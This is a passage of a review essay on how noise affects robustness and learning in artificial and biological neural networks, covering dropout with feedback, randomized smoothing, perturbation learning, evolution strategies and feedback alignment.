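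Dropout only loosely imitates synaptic noise. It normally stops when training ends, whereas synapses keep failing throughout life. It also silences a unit's output to all its targets at once, while release failures at different synapses are mostly independent. Evidence that dropout helps is therefore evidence about the effect of noise during learning.

### Dropout combined with feedback

The best-known recent claim that brain-like noise makes vision robust comes from *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2025). Later visual areas in the brain send many signals back to earlier ones, but most artificial vision systems lack such feedback. Greco and colleagues studied whether feedback makes recognition more robust and whether this depends on noise.

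Their networks had three layers and processed each picture for ten time steps, classifying it at every step. Every layer also received its own activity from the previous step. Half of the networks had an extra pathway from the top layer back to the bottom one. The researchers gave the other half more units, so that both kinds had about 1.6 million adjustable values. They trained each kind ten times with dropout of 0.5 and ten times without it, on 50,000 small, uncorrupted colour pictures of ten kinds of object. All four versions classified about 70 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and those without feedback did slightly better.

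The first test added strong random noise to between 5 and 95 per cent of the pixels. Without dropout, the networks with feedback did worse than those without it. With dropout, they beat all the other networks. Combining feedback and dropout also gave the best balance of speed and accuracy when a network could stop as soon as it was confident. The combined network was about twice as fast as the plain network and lost about 10 per cent in accuracy.

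Greco and colleagues explain this by the activity in the first layer. Dropout alone spread that activity over many more independent patterns. Feedback, which sends the top layer's provisional estimate of the object back to the first layer, confined it to fewer. On their account, dropout stops units from depending too closely on one another, and feedback keeps the result stable.

A simpler effect may also have contributed. The researchers drew fresh noise at each of the ten time steps, so a network that carried its guess forward could average over the noise and reduce it by a factor of up to about three. The grain in a photograph stays the same however long one looks at it, and the experiment does not show how well the combination would do on such an image.

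The second test used adversarial examples. Combining feedback with dropout again worked best, but feedback without dropout also helped against the stronger attacks. The paper's summary overstates the result by giving the impression that feedback helps only with dropout. idw's *Brain research* (2026), a press release for the version in the journal *Patterns*, repeats that feedback alone brought little benefit. Other work also finds some benefit from feedback. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* reports modest gains in robustness in a network that combines sight and sound. Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues, in *On the role of feedback in image recognition*, found that networks came to rely more on signals from higher layers as the noise in the image increased.

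The attack was also weak. It calculates once how the error changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates after each. Greco and colleagues made their adversarial pictures on a separate two-layer network, so the attack did not use the weights of the networks under test. At the strongest setting, which changed each pixel by up to 5 per cent of its range, the accuracy of all four versions still fell to roughly 34 to 40 per cent.

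A network can look robust to one-step attacks and fail completely against many-step ones. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested an undefended network against both kinds of attack, with the same limit on how far each pixel could change. It recognised 16 per cent of pictures after the one-step attack and none after the many-step attack.

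Greco and colleagues tested only one regulariser, dropout. A penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, might combine with feedback just as well. Until someone tests that, their result is better evidence that regularisation helps networks with feedback than that noise does.

### Noise that matches the disturbance

Preble and colleagues asked whether it matters how noise is correlated across units. They took a small network trained to recognise pictures of clothing, showed it clean and altered versions of the same pictures, and recorded how the alteration changed activity in its second layer. They then added random noise to that layer, giving the noise the same correlations across units as those changes, and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. The later layers learned to ignore the kind of variation that the alteration causes.

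Correlations can concentrate a network's noise along the patterns of activity that a disturbance affects. Suppose a blur shifts the activity of 100 units along a single pattern, and the total noise variance is 100. The noise has a variance of 1 along that pattern if it is spread evenly, and 100 if it is all concentrated there. Concentrating the noise therefore trains the network on disturbances ten times as large along that pattern, but on none in other directions.

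The table gives the percentage of pictures the networks recognised. Within each row, the three kinds of noise had the same total variance.

| Disturbance | Correlated noise | Independent noise, different for each unit | Independent noise, equal in all units | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 50 | 39 | 35 | 16 |
| Many-step attack | 35 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
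| Rotation | 63 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

Independent noise helped against attacks but not against blur or rotation. Correlated noise helped against nearly everything, but no kind of noise helped against elastic distortion.

The benefit carried over well between attacks. Noise modelled on one many-step attack protected about as well against the others, and noise modelled on simple random static in the image worked nearly as well. Among everyday alterations, the benefit mostly carried over only between similar ones, such as snow and a change in brightness. A network with noise modelled on blur, for example, was no better at recognising rotated pictures than one with no noise. An engineer therefore has to know which kind of everyday alteration to expect.

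Anyone who has the blurred pictures needed to model the noise could also train on them directly. Preble and colleagues did not compare their method with direct training for blur or rotation. For attacks, they compared it with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Adversarial training did better, with 74 per cent accuracy against 57 per cent on one many-step attack. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Preble and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and accept that a brain has no obvious way to compare clean and altered versions of the same scene.

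Much of the variability in the cortex is shared between neurons. Venkatesh et al. (2024) found in *The Role of Cortical Varibility in Supporting Few-Shot Generalization* that variability in the visual cortex of mice lies along the directions in which members of the same category differ. When the mice were engaged in a task, it shrank in the direction that mattered for the task. A brain that learned from activity varying in this way could learn from a few examples which differences to ignore. The mouse recordings fit that idea but do not test it, because nobody changed the variability and measured what the mice learned.

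### Noise that helps training succeed

Noise can also affect whether a network learns a task at all. Spiking networks are hard to train because spikes are all or nothing. *Exploiting noise as a resource for computation and learning* adds noise to each unit's voltage, so the probability of a spike rises smoothly with the input, which gives training a gradient to follow. The resulting networks were competitive in accuracy and more robust to several disturbances, including adversarial attacks.

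Rungratsameetaweemana, Kim and colleagues, in *Random noise promotes slow heterogeneous synaptic dynamics*, trained networks on a memory task. Each network received a signal of +1 or −1, then a second signal after a quarter-second delay, and had to report whether the two matched. The networks had 200 units each, 80 per cent excitatory and 20 per cent inhibitory. Backpropagation adjusted both the connections and the time constant of each unit's synapses.

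Without added noise, 33 of 50 networks learned the task within the time allowed. With ten channels of random noise feeding into the units during training, all 50 did. Among the networks that learned, those with noise needed about as many trials as those without. The networks trained with noise also coped better with noisy input and with delays of up to 1.25 seconds.

The noise seems to have worked by slowing the network down. After training with noise, units had longer time constants, especially the inhibitory ones, and a group of slow units kept firing through the delay. Slow synapses alone were not enough. When the researchers set all the time constants in a network trained without noise to the maximum, its performance dropped, presumably because its connections suited faster units.

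Part of the gain in robustness is not very surprising, because the tests added random noise inside the networks and only one group had trained with such noise. In two tasks that required no memory, noise gave no benefit and slowed learning. Two thirds of the networks learned the memory task without noise, so in this model noise makes learning more reliable but is not essential. Rungratsameetaweemana had a different view in *Harnessing Chaos*, a Columbia University news article, telling Choi (2025) that noise might be essential for computations like memory.

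### Networks that need their noise after training

In the experiments described so far, noise may have helped only during training. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on a simple task. They then froze the connections and tested the networks on a harder version that was not used in training. The networks did worse when the noise was removed.

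In the simple task, a network saw one of eight symbols five times in a row and chose between two actions. Each symbol predicted the better action with a different reliability. In the harder task, the network saw a sequence of different symbols and had to combine several uncertain clues. Noise-free networks used only the first symbol. Networks with random noise in every unit combined the symbols and gave more weight to the reliable ones. They chose correctly 87 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the best possible method and 85 per cent for networks trained with dropout.

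The training task explains the difference. A noise-free network can read the symbol perfectly the first time, so it gains nothing by attending to the four repeats. A noisy network reads the symbol unreliably each time and does better by averaging all five readings, which cuts the error by more than half if the errors are independent. Averaging repeats of one symbol is nearly the same skill as combining different symbols, so the noisy network had already learned what the harder task required.

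A second pair of tasks involved two slot machines. During training, one machine paid out 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, and these odds stayed fixed within each game. In the test, the odds swapped halfway through. Noise-free networks stuck with their first choice, while networks with moderate noise soon switched.

Findling and Wyart then removed the noise from the trained networks. Those that had learned with dropout or noisy input improved, as one would expect if the noise had only regularised them. Those with noise in their units got much worse at combining symbols and slower to switch machines. This decline could just mean that they had adapted to the noise. But networks trained with noise in their units also outperformed networks that had never had noise, which is stronger evidence that it helped. Noise seems to push a network out of a settled state, so that new evidence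 can change it.

Noise helped only when the test differed from the training. When Findling and Wyart trained networks on machines that swapped, noisy and noise-free networks did almost equally well, and removing the noise then improved performance. So noise made up for experience that training had not provided. Noise is also not the only way to get this flexibility. Findling and Wyart cite noise-free networks with a different kind of unit that can be trained on one rate of change and then adjust to new ones.

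The noisy networks resembled people in one unexpected way. The amount of noise in each unit stayed the same, but the random error in the network's overall decision grew with the size of the update, as Findling and colleagues had found in human learners in 2019. In an online experiment with 198 people, those with moderate noise in their learning earned more points than those with the least. This is a correlation, and people with little measurable noise may differ in other ways, such as paying less attention to what they win.

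### Random defences that hid the slope

Noise that stays on makes a network harder to attack, because an attacker who calculates how the error changes with each pixel gets a different answer each time. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that this protection often fails. They examined nine new defences that had been presented at a leading conference as secure against attackers who know the whole network. Seven relied on making calculations of this kind useless to the attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

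Two of the broken defences used randomness. One randomly switched off units in a trained network, much as dropout does, and the other randomly resized each image and added a border. The attacker could defeat both just by running the network many times and averaging the gradients. If the random part of the gradient is ten times as large as the true part, averaging over 400 runs reduces it to half the size of the true part. This kind of randomness slows an attack but doesn't remove the network's weaknesses.

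Later researchers had to meet that objection. In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues built VOneNet by replacing the first layers of image-recognition networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, including noise like that of real neurons. The networks were considerably more robust than the originals to a mixture of attacks and corruptions, even though the attacks averaged over the noise. They kept much of the improvement when the researchers switched the noise off after training, so some of the benefit came from what the later layers had learned from noisy signals, as expected if the noise acts as a regulariser.

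The same objection applies to Preble and colleagues' results, since none of the attacks they used, in their standard form, averages over the network's noise. The noisy networks' advantage over networks without noise might shrink against an attack that did.

### A guarantee that comes from noise

There is one way to use noise against adversaries that carries a mathematical proof. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change to the image this can withstand. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then no change smaller than

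R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies as "cat" and 10 per cent as "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

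The proof works by finding the worst network that fits what we know. Shifting the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the networks that call 90 per cent of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most when the cloud moves is one that divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, a change of size s leaves the probability of "cat" at

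Φ(1.28 − s/σ).

In the worst-case network, the original label's share of the predictions falls to 75 per cent with a change of 0.3 and to 50 per cent at 0.64, where "dog" can win. Every other network does at least as well, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works inside. It also holds against an attacker who averages over the noise, because it applies to the average.

The guarantee covers only small changes to an image. An attacker limited to a change of size 0.64 could alter one pixel value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical photograph for such tests, the same change would alter each value by less than half a level. The noise the method adds is about 300 times larger than the change the guarantee covers. A common test lets an attacker alter every value by up to 4 levels, which can produce a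 change of size about 6.

Noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A standard network of the type they used classifies about 76 per cent of these images correctly.

| Size of change guarded against | Best noise level σ | Correct with a guarantee (%) | Correct on unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
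| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |

The method is also slow, because nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a large network and the system has to estimate them from samples. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that this typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each image. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be guaranteed. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can only be 99.9 per cent sure that the true probability is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 when σ is 0.5. With 1,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 1.2.

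### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing is still the most common way to give large networks a guarantee of this kind, because exact methods work only on much smaller ones. Many newer systems pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before classifying it. This cleaning step has raised accuracy most for small changes to the image.

The conflict between accuracy and protection comes partly from using the same noise level for every image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the level for each image separately. An attacker could undo the guarantee by altering an image slightly to change that choice, so they smooth the choice too. One smoothed network picks the noise level, and its choice cannot change within a certain radius of the image. A second smoothed network then classifies the image, and the final guaranteed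 radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

On small pictures, for changes of size 0.5 to 1, their method guaranteed 16 to 20 per cent more correct answers than earlier methods with adjustable noise. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would rise to about 58 to 60. The method took about 60 per cent more computing than ordinary smoothing. Other researchers are trying to reduce the computing that such methods need, as in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

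Researchers often compare such methods by the average guaranteed radius over all images, counting wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against this practice. Under the formula, the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, so a useless system that calls every image a cat would, in principle, have an infinite average as long as some images show cats.

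The guarantee also applies to only one kind of threat. It does not cover a rotated image, a sticker over part of a road sign, or a photograph from a camera the network has never met, unless someone proves a separate version for that change. The method was designed for choosing among fixed labels, so it does not apply directly to systems that write text. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

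Smoothing is still the clearest case of noise helping a trained network, because the proof needs the noise. It also has some bearing on brains, because the formula for a shifted image holds even for a single noisy look, without the 100,000 votes. If random noise at the eye leaves an animal 90 per cent likely to see a cat, a small change to the scene cannot suddenly reduce that probability to zero. This protection depends on noise that enters before the network magnifies the change, so noise in the eye would provide it more directly than noise deep in the cortex. As in the table, the noise would also make the animal less reliable at seeing an unaltered cat.

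### Whether neurons resist attacks

Much of the interest in brain-like noise comes from the belief that brains, unlike artificial networks, resist adversarial examples. Chong Guo, James DiCarlo and colleagues tested part of this belief in 2022. They designed small changes to images to disturb individual neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that represents objects, and recorded the neurons' responses.

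The neurons were about as sensitive to these changes as the units of adversarially trained networks, but their true sensitivity could be higher. An attacker can calculate the slope of an artificial unit's response exactly. For each neuron, the researchers had to use an artificial network that imitated it, and a better imitation might have produced a stronger attack.

The monkey as a whole may still be more robust than its neurons, because it can combine many of them and look again. Later experiments suggest that small, deliberate changes to images can mislead people too. In 2023 Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to design small changes to photographs, and these often made people report a different kind of object. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks had little effect. Also in 2023, Vijay Veerabadran, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues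 found that changes meant to mislead networks, too slight for most people to notice, shifted people's judgements slightly in the same direction.

These findings weaken the argument that brains must owe their robustness to noise. Without any added noise, adversarial training brings artificial units to about the same sensitivity as the monkey neurons by showing the network the attacks. Monkeys do not train on adversarial examples, so something else must make their neurons robust. Candidates include noise, the variety of what an animal sees as it moves through the world, and the feedback that Greco and colleagues studied.

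## Whether networks can learn well without a central error signal

Nearly all the networks in the noise experiments were trained with backpropagation, but brains have no known way of carrying it out. Brains must therefore have some other way to determine which synapses to change after a success or a mistake. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

### Why backpropagation is hard to find in a brain

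Suppose an early neuron excites a later one through a synapse of strength 0.8, and the later neuron is too active. Backpropagation multiplies the later neuron's error by 0.8 to calculate how much the early neuron contributed to it. A computer reads the 0.8 from memory. But a synapse carries signals in only one direction, so in a brain the error would have to return through a second synapse that also had a strength of 0.8. No known mechanism lets one synapse read the strength of another, a difficulty called the weight transport problem.

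Werfel, Xie and Seung (2005) list further obstacles in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*. Neurons would have to distinguish error signals from ordinary ones and treat the two differently. To learn something that unfolds over time, such as a movement, the network would also have to run backwards through its own activity.

### Hebb's rule and a broadcast reward

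The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron helps to make the receiving one fire. Modellers usually write this as

Δw = ηxy,

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y that of the receiving one, and η a small constant. The rule needs only signals available at the synapse. As Feng and Du note, it tends to make a neuron follow the strongest pattern in its inputs, which helps a brain find structure in what it senses. But it contains no measure of success, so it strengthens mistakes as readily as good responses.

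An obvious fix is to multiply the change in each synapse by a reward R that the brain broadcasts to all its synapses, for example through dopamine. Dopamine spreads through the fluid between cells, so it can signal success to many synapses but cannot single out the ones responsible. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* explains that this fix works badly because most terms in the product of reward, input and output are unrelated to whether the output earned the reward.

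Suppose the input is 1, the output is 10 plus a random fluctuation of +1 or −1, and the reward is 3 plus 0.2 times the fluctuation. Higher output increases the reward, so the synapse should strengthen a little.

| What multiplies the input | Change when the output is 11 | Change when the output is 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward × output | 35.2 | 25.2 | 30.2 |
| (Reward − expected reward) × output | 2.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
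| (Reward − expected reward) × fluctuation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the average change is almost entirely the product of the usual reward and the usual output, so the synapse would grow even if the output had no effect on the reward. Subtracting the expected reward corrects the average, but individual changes are about ten times too large and alternate in direction. Multiplying by the fluctuation alone gives the right change both times. This rule is a form of perturbation learning, in which a network makes random changes and keeps those followed by a better outcome.

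There is little direct evidence that brains use such a rule. In 2018 Guy Bouvier and colleagues proposed one for the cerebellum, in which certain synapses weaken only when an error signal follows a spontaneous disturbance. According to *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning*, existing data on the control of eye movements do not support their proposal.

### How many trials perturbation learning needs

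In Feng and Du's rule, each synapse multiplies its own random shift by the resulting change in performance. This moves synapses in the right direction on average, but single updates are almost entirely noise, and the amount of noise depends on the number of weights.

Let g be the gradient, which lists how much performance would improve per unit change in each of n weights, and let |g| be its length. On each trial, every weight shifts by an independent random amount with variance 1, in units small enough that performance changes linearly with the shift. The change in performance depends only on u, the component of the shift along g, and equals |g|u. The rule multiplies the whole shift by this change.

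Along g, the update is |g|u², which averages |g|. In each of the other n − 1 directions, it is |g|u times an unrelated random number, which averages zero but has a variance of |g|². Averaging K trials divides that variance by K. Added up over all the irrelevant directions, the sideways movement then has a typical length of |g|√(n/K). The alignment between the update and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, is therefore about

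1/√(1 + n/K) = √(K/(K + n)).

For a network with a million weights:

| Trials averaged | Alignment with the gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.95 |

Backpropagation finds the exact direction for the same examples with one run forwards and one backwards.

Even tiny networks can learn slowly for other reasons. In Bhatia and Banerjee's *Watch a Brain Learn* (2026), a simulated creature with three adjustable weights learns by this method to swim towards a light, and takes about 2,000 tries to become expert. With only three weights, the formula gives a single try an alignment of 0.5, so the sideways movement is not the main difficulty. Learning is probably slow because the result of one try is an unreliable measure of how good the wiring is.

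A human brain has over a hundred trillion synapses. At one trial a second, an 80-year life allows about 2.5 billion trials, which would bring the alignment to 0.005. If brains learn by perturbation, something must make the problem much smaller than one would expect from the number of synapses.

### Perturbing neurons instead of synapses

Weight perturbation adds a random shift to each weight, while node perturbation adds one to each neuron's total input. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, node perturbation needs only 1,000 shifts instead of a million. Because a neuron adds up its inputs, multiplying its shift by a synapse's input gives that synapse's share of the change.

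Werfel and colleagues calculated how fast three methods can train a single layer with N inputs and M outputs to copy another such layer. When each method uses its best learning rate, exact gradient descent reduces the error by a fraction of about 1/N with each example, node perturbation by about 1/(MN) and weight perturbation by about 1/(MN²). With 20 inputs and 25 outputs, cutting the error by about 63 per cent takes roughly 20 examples with gradient descent, 500 with node perturbation and 10,000 with weight perturbation.

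They also found that all three methods learn equally fast if the learning rate is low enough, because small sideways movements hardly affect the error. But that limits gradient descent to a speed the slowest method can reach, so it loses its advantage.

The noise also leaves a lasting error. In Werfel and colleagues' formulas, smaller random shifts or a lower learning rate reduce this error, but a lower rate can also slow learning, and learning stops without any shifts. *Computing and learning in the presence of neural noise*, the abstract of an invited NeurIPS talk, describes a network that also needs noise to learn, even though noise corrupts what its neurons represent. The network learns to use the connections among its neurons to limit this corruption.

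Hiratani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning*, studied networks with a hidden layer. Learning time hardly depended on the size of that layer, which is encouraging for large networks. But whenever the network could not reproduce its target exactly, node perturbation was unstable, because the weights drifted at random until they became very large. This probably happens because some error always remains in such a network, so random shifts keep changing the error and the weights keep moving even when there is nothing left to learn. Holding the size of the weights constant stopped the drift but biased the learning. The instability is a serious limit because real tasks seldom allow a perfect solution.

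### Why the task matters more than the number of synapses

Werfel and colleagues pointed out that they had analysed something like a worst case, in which every direction in the input matters equally. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, analysed tasks more like those an animal faces. The inputs to a group of neurons often vary in only about ten independent ways, even if there are thousands of input fibres. Weight changes that don't alter the response to those ten patterns don't affect performance.

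In their model, the average error falls on each trial, at the best learning rate, by a fraction of

1/(M·N_eff + 2),

where M is the number of outputs and N_eff the number of independent patterns in the input. With 1,000 outputs and 1,000 input fibres, there are a million weights. If the input has only ten independent patterns, cutting the error by 63 per cent takes about 10,000 trials instead of a million.

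Züge and colleagues also found that weight perturbation is not necessarily worse than node perturbation. During a movement or a song, node perturbation needs fresh noise at each moment to explore what a neuron should do and when. Weight perturbation changes each synapse once and keeps the change for the whole trial. The two methods learned at the same speed, but node perturbation left a larger final error as trials grew longer. Their analysis suggests that experimenters could tell which method an animal uses by putting several subtasks into each trial, which should reduce the number of trials needed with weight perturbation but not with node perturbation.

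A brain could therefore learn some tasks by perturbation in a realistic number of trials, provided the input is simple and the network has few outputs. Recognising images is a harder test. The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits that networks with one hidden layer and about 80,000 weights classified correctly. The middle row comes from Züge and colleagues, and the others come from Inoue's *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026).

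| Amount of training | Weight perturbation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passes through the 60,000 training images | 90.2 | 97.4 |
| 50,000 updates, 1,000 images each | 92.3 | 97.7 |
| 450,000 updates, 10,000 images each | 97.0 | 97.5 to 98 |

Weight perturbation nearly catches up with backpropagation in the last row, but that row represents 75,000 passes through the training images. The backpropagation figure there is the network's best score, which it reached early in training.

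Weight perturbation did worse in deeper networks. With five hidden layers, it scored 73.1 per cent after ten passes. In longer runs, it collapsed when each update used 4,000 images and reached about 93 per cent with 10,000. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a partial remedy, transforming each layer's inputs so that they are no longer correlated. Handwritten digits are among the easiest tests in machine learning, so a method that struggles with them in five layers is far from being able to train a modern system from scratch.

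### How 30 trials can train seven billion weights

Recent work on language models seems to contradict this. Evolution strategies, a form of weight perturbation, make many randomly altered copies of a network, score each one, and move the original towards the copies that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues' *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used this method to fine-tune language models with up to eight billion weights, training them further on a particular task. Each round used only 30 copies, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights at most.

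The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Fine-tuning with evolution strategies raised the share of puzzles that one model with seven billion weights solved from 31 to 67 per cent. Standard backpropagation methods raised it to between 53 and 55 per cent, even though the researchers tuned the settings of those methods separately for each model and used a single group of settings for evolution strategies. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), a later comparison on a different model, reports a smaller gap, with 75 to 79 per cent for evolution strategies and 75 per cent for the gradient-based method.

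With 30 trials and seven billion weights, the formula gives an alignment of 0.000065, so for every unit the model moves in a useful direction, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from their own analysis in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. The formula is right, but the irrelevant movement does little harm.

Their model of the process shows why. Suppose an update moves the weights a distance α along the gradient. Averaging N copies leaves a random movement with variance α²/N in every other direction. How much this costs depends on the curvature in each direction, which measures how quickly performance falls as the weights move either way. If S is the sum of the curvatures over all directions, the expected gain is at best

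α|g| − α²S/(2N).

So an update helps if N is greater than αS/(2|g|), which does not include the number of weights. If all seven billion directions were equally curved, S and the number of copies needed would both grow with the number of weights. If only one direction in a million is curved and the rest are flat, the method needs one-millionth as many copies. In Dailey and colleagues' tests, the improvement per round stopped growing at about 30 copies, though the random movement kept shrinking as they added more.

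Hoy and colleagues' measurements also suggest that most directions are flat. If the irrelevant movement is a random walk, the total distance after T rounds should be about α√(nT/N). For their model, with four billion weights, this gives 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. The gradient-based method reached similar accuracy after moving only 1.00 and 1.84.

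Dailey and colleagues also noticed that, for most of training, all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. In so many dimensions, all the random changes have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences in score reflect the gradient. If the original solves 600 puzzles and the copies solve between 540 and 560, the changes to the copies that solved 560 still indicate the better direction. Smaller changes produced some copies that beat the original but led to slower learning, because the score varies irregularly when the weights change a little.

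Researchers disagree on some details. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the sideways drift makes training unstable and that the search should cover far fewer dimensions. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) found that two copies can be enough for capable models if the scores are not rescaled each round.

The earlier training, which used backpropagation, probably explains much of this. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that many weight settings near those of a large trained model do better on a given task, whereas such settings are very rare around a small model. With a large model, making 5,000 random guesses and combining the best ones by vote was competitive with standard fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*,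 had already shown that fine-tuning works as well when it can change the weights in only a small number of directions.

Perturbation can also train a network from scratch. Dailey and colleagues trained an image network with 60,000 random starting weights using 16 copies a round, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a language model trained from scratch, though only with very large populations. The method works best when refining a network that already works. Evolution and development may put the brain in a similar position, in which case perturbation would suit adult songbirds adjusting the pitch of a settled song better than an infant learning to see.

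### Sending errors back without copying weights

Other researchers keep backpropagation's detailed error signals but try to remove the need for feedback synapses that match the forward ones. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if the errors return through fixed random connections, a method they called feedback alignment.

A chain of two connections shows how feedback alignment can work. Let the output be w₂w₁ for an input of 1, let the target be 1, and start with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = −0.5. Backpropagation would multiply the error by w₂ to correct w₁. Feedback alignment instead uses a fixed number, say 1, which here has the wrong sign. At first w₁ moves the wrong way, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the error rises from 1.05 to 1.21. But as w₁ grows, the usual correction to w₂, the error times w₁, keeps raising w₂. On the ninth step w₂ becomes positive,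 so the forward connection has adapted to match the sign of the fixed backward one, and the error continues to fall.

In large networks this adaptation is only rough. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* that feedback alignment performs poorly on hard image recognition. They tested two ways for the backward connections to learn the right strengths, and both did almost as well as backpropagation on the ImageNet photographs.

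The weight mirror uses noise to make backward weights proportional to forward ones. Suppose the neurons in one layer fire at random and independently, with variance σ². A neuron in the next layer receives the sum of their activity, each multiplied by its forward weight. If we multiply this sum by the activity of one sending neuron and average over time, the contributions of the others cancel, leaving σ² times that neuron's forward weight. A backward synapse between the same two neurons that grows in proportion to this product, as in Hebb's rule, therefore becomes proportional to the forward one.

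The algebra is the same as for perturbation learning, except that n is the number of inputs to one neuron, not the number of weights in the network. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, 10,000 random patterns give an alignment of 0.95, and all the neurons in a layer can learn from the same patterns. Noise is therefore much better for measuring connections than for finding the gradient directly.

Noise can solve the weight transport problem, but a second method does so without it. In 1994, John Kolen and Jordan Pollack suggested that the forward and backward synapses could make the same changes, since both have access to the same two signals, while both also decay slowly. Identical changes don't affect the difference in strength between the two synapses, so the decay gradually removes it. If each synapse loses 0.1 per cent of its strength at every step, less than 1 per cent of the initial mismatch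 remains after 5,000 steps.

Later methods try to model neurons more realistically. A weight mirror needs a separate period of random firing, but *Learning efficient backprojections across cortical hierarchies in real time* (2022) uses noise that changes much faster than the signals, so a synapse can tell them apart and learn while the network is working. Guerguiev, Kording and Richards's *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (2019) uses the fact that a neuron either spikes or doesn't. When a neuron's voltage barely reaches or barely misses the threshold, whether it fires is largely chance, so comparing what follows in the two cases reveals the effect of a spike. The resulting backward connections outperformed feedback alignment on several image tasks.

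The most recent version is spike-based alignment learning, by Timo Gierlich and colleagues (2026). According to *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks*, a summary from the European neuroscience organisation EBRAINS, small variations in the timing of two neurons' spikes carry information about any mismatch between the connections that join them. Each connection can then correct itself using only the activity at its two ends. The method matched existing approaches in several kinds of network, including a deep one that classified images, and it tolerated differences between components, which matters for chips with imprecise parts. The summary does not compare it with Kolen and Pollack's noise-free method, so it is unclear how much the noise adds.

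Random activity may also help before learning begins. In 2024 Jeonghwan Cheon, Sang Wan Lee and Se-Bum Paik trained networks with feedback alignment, first on random inputs paired with random labels, then on real images. The random phase aligned the forward weights with the fixed backward ones. The networks later learned about as fast as with backpropagation, and they did better on unfamiliar data than networks without the random phase. Cheon and colleagues compare the random phase to the spontaneous activity in an animal's brain before birth. The comparison is loose, because the random patterns served as training data and the networks still received an exact error for each one.

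### Several rules in one neuron

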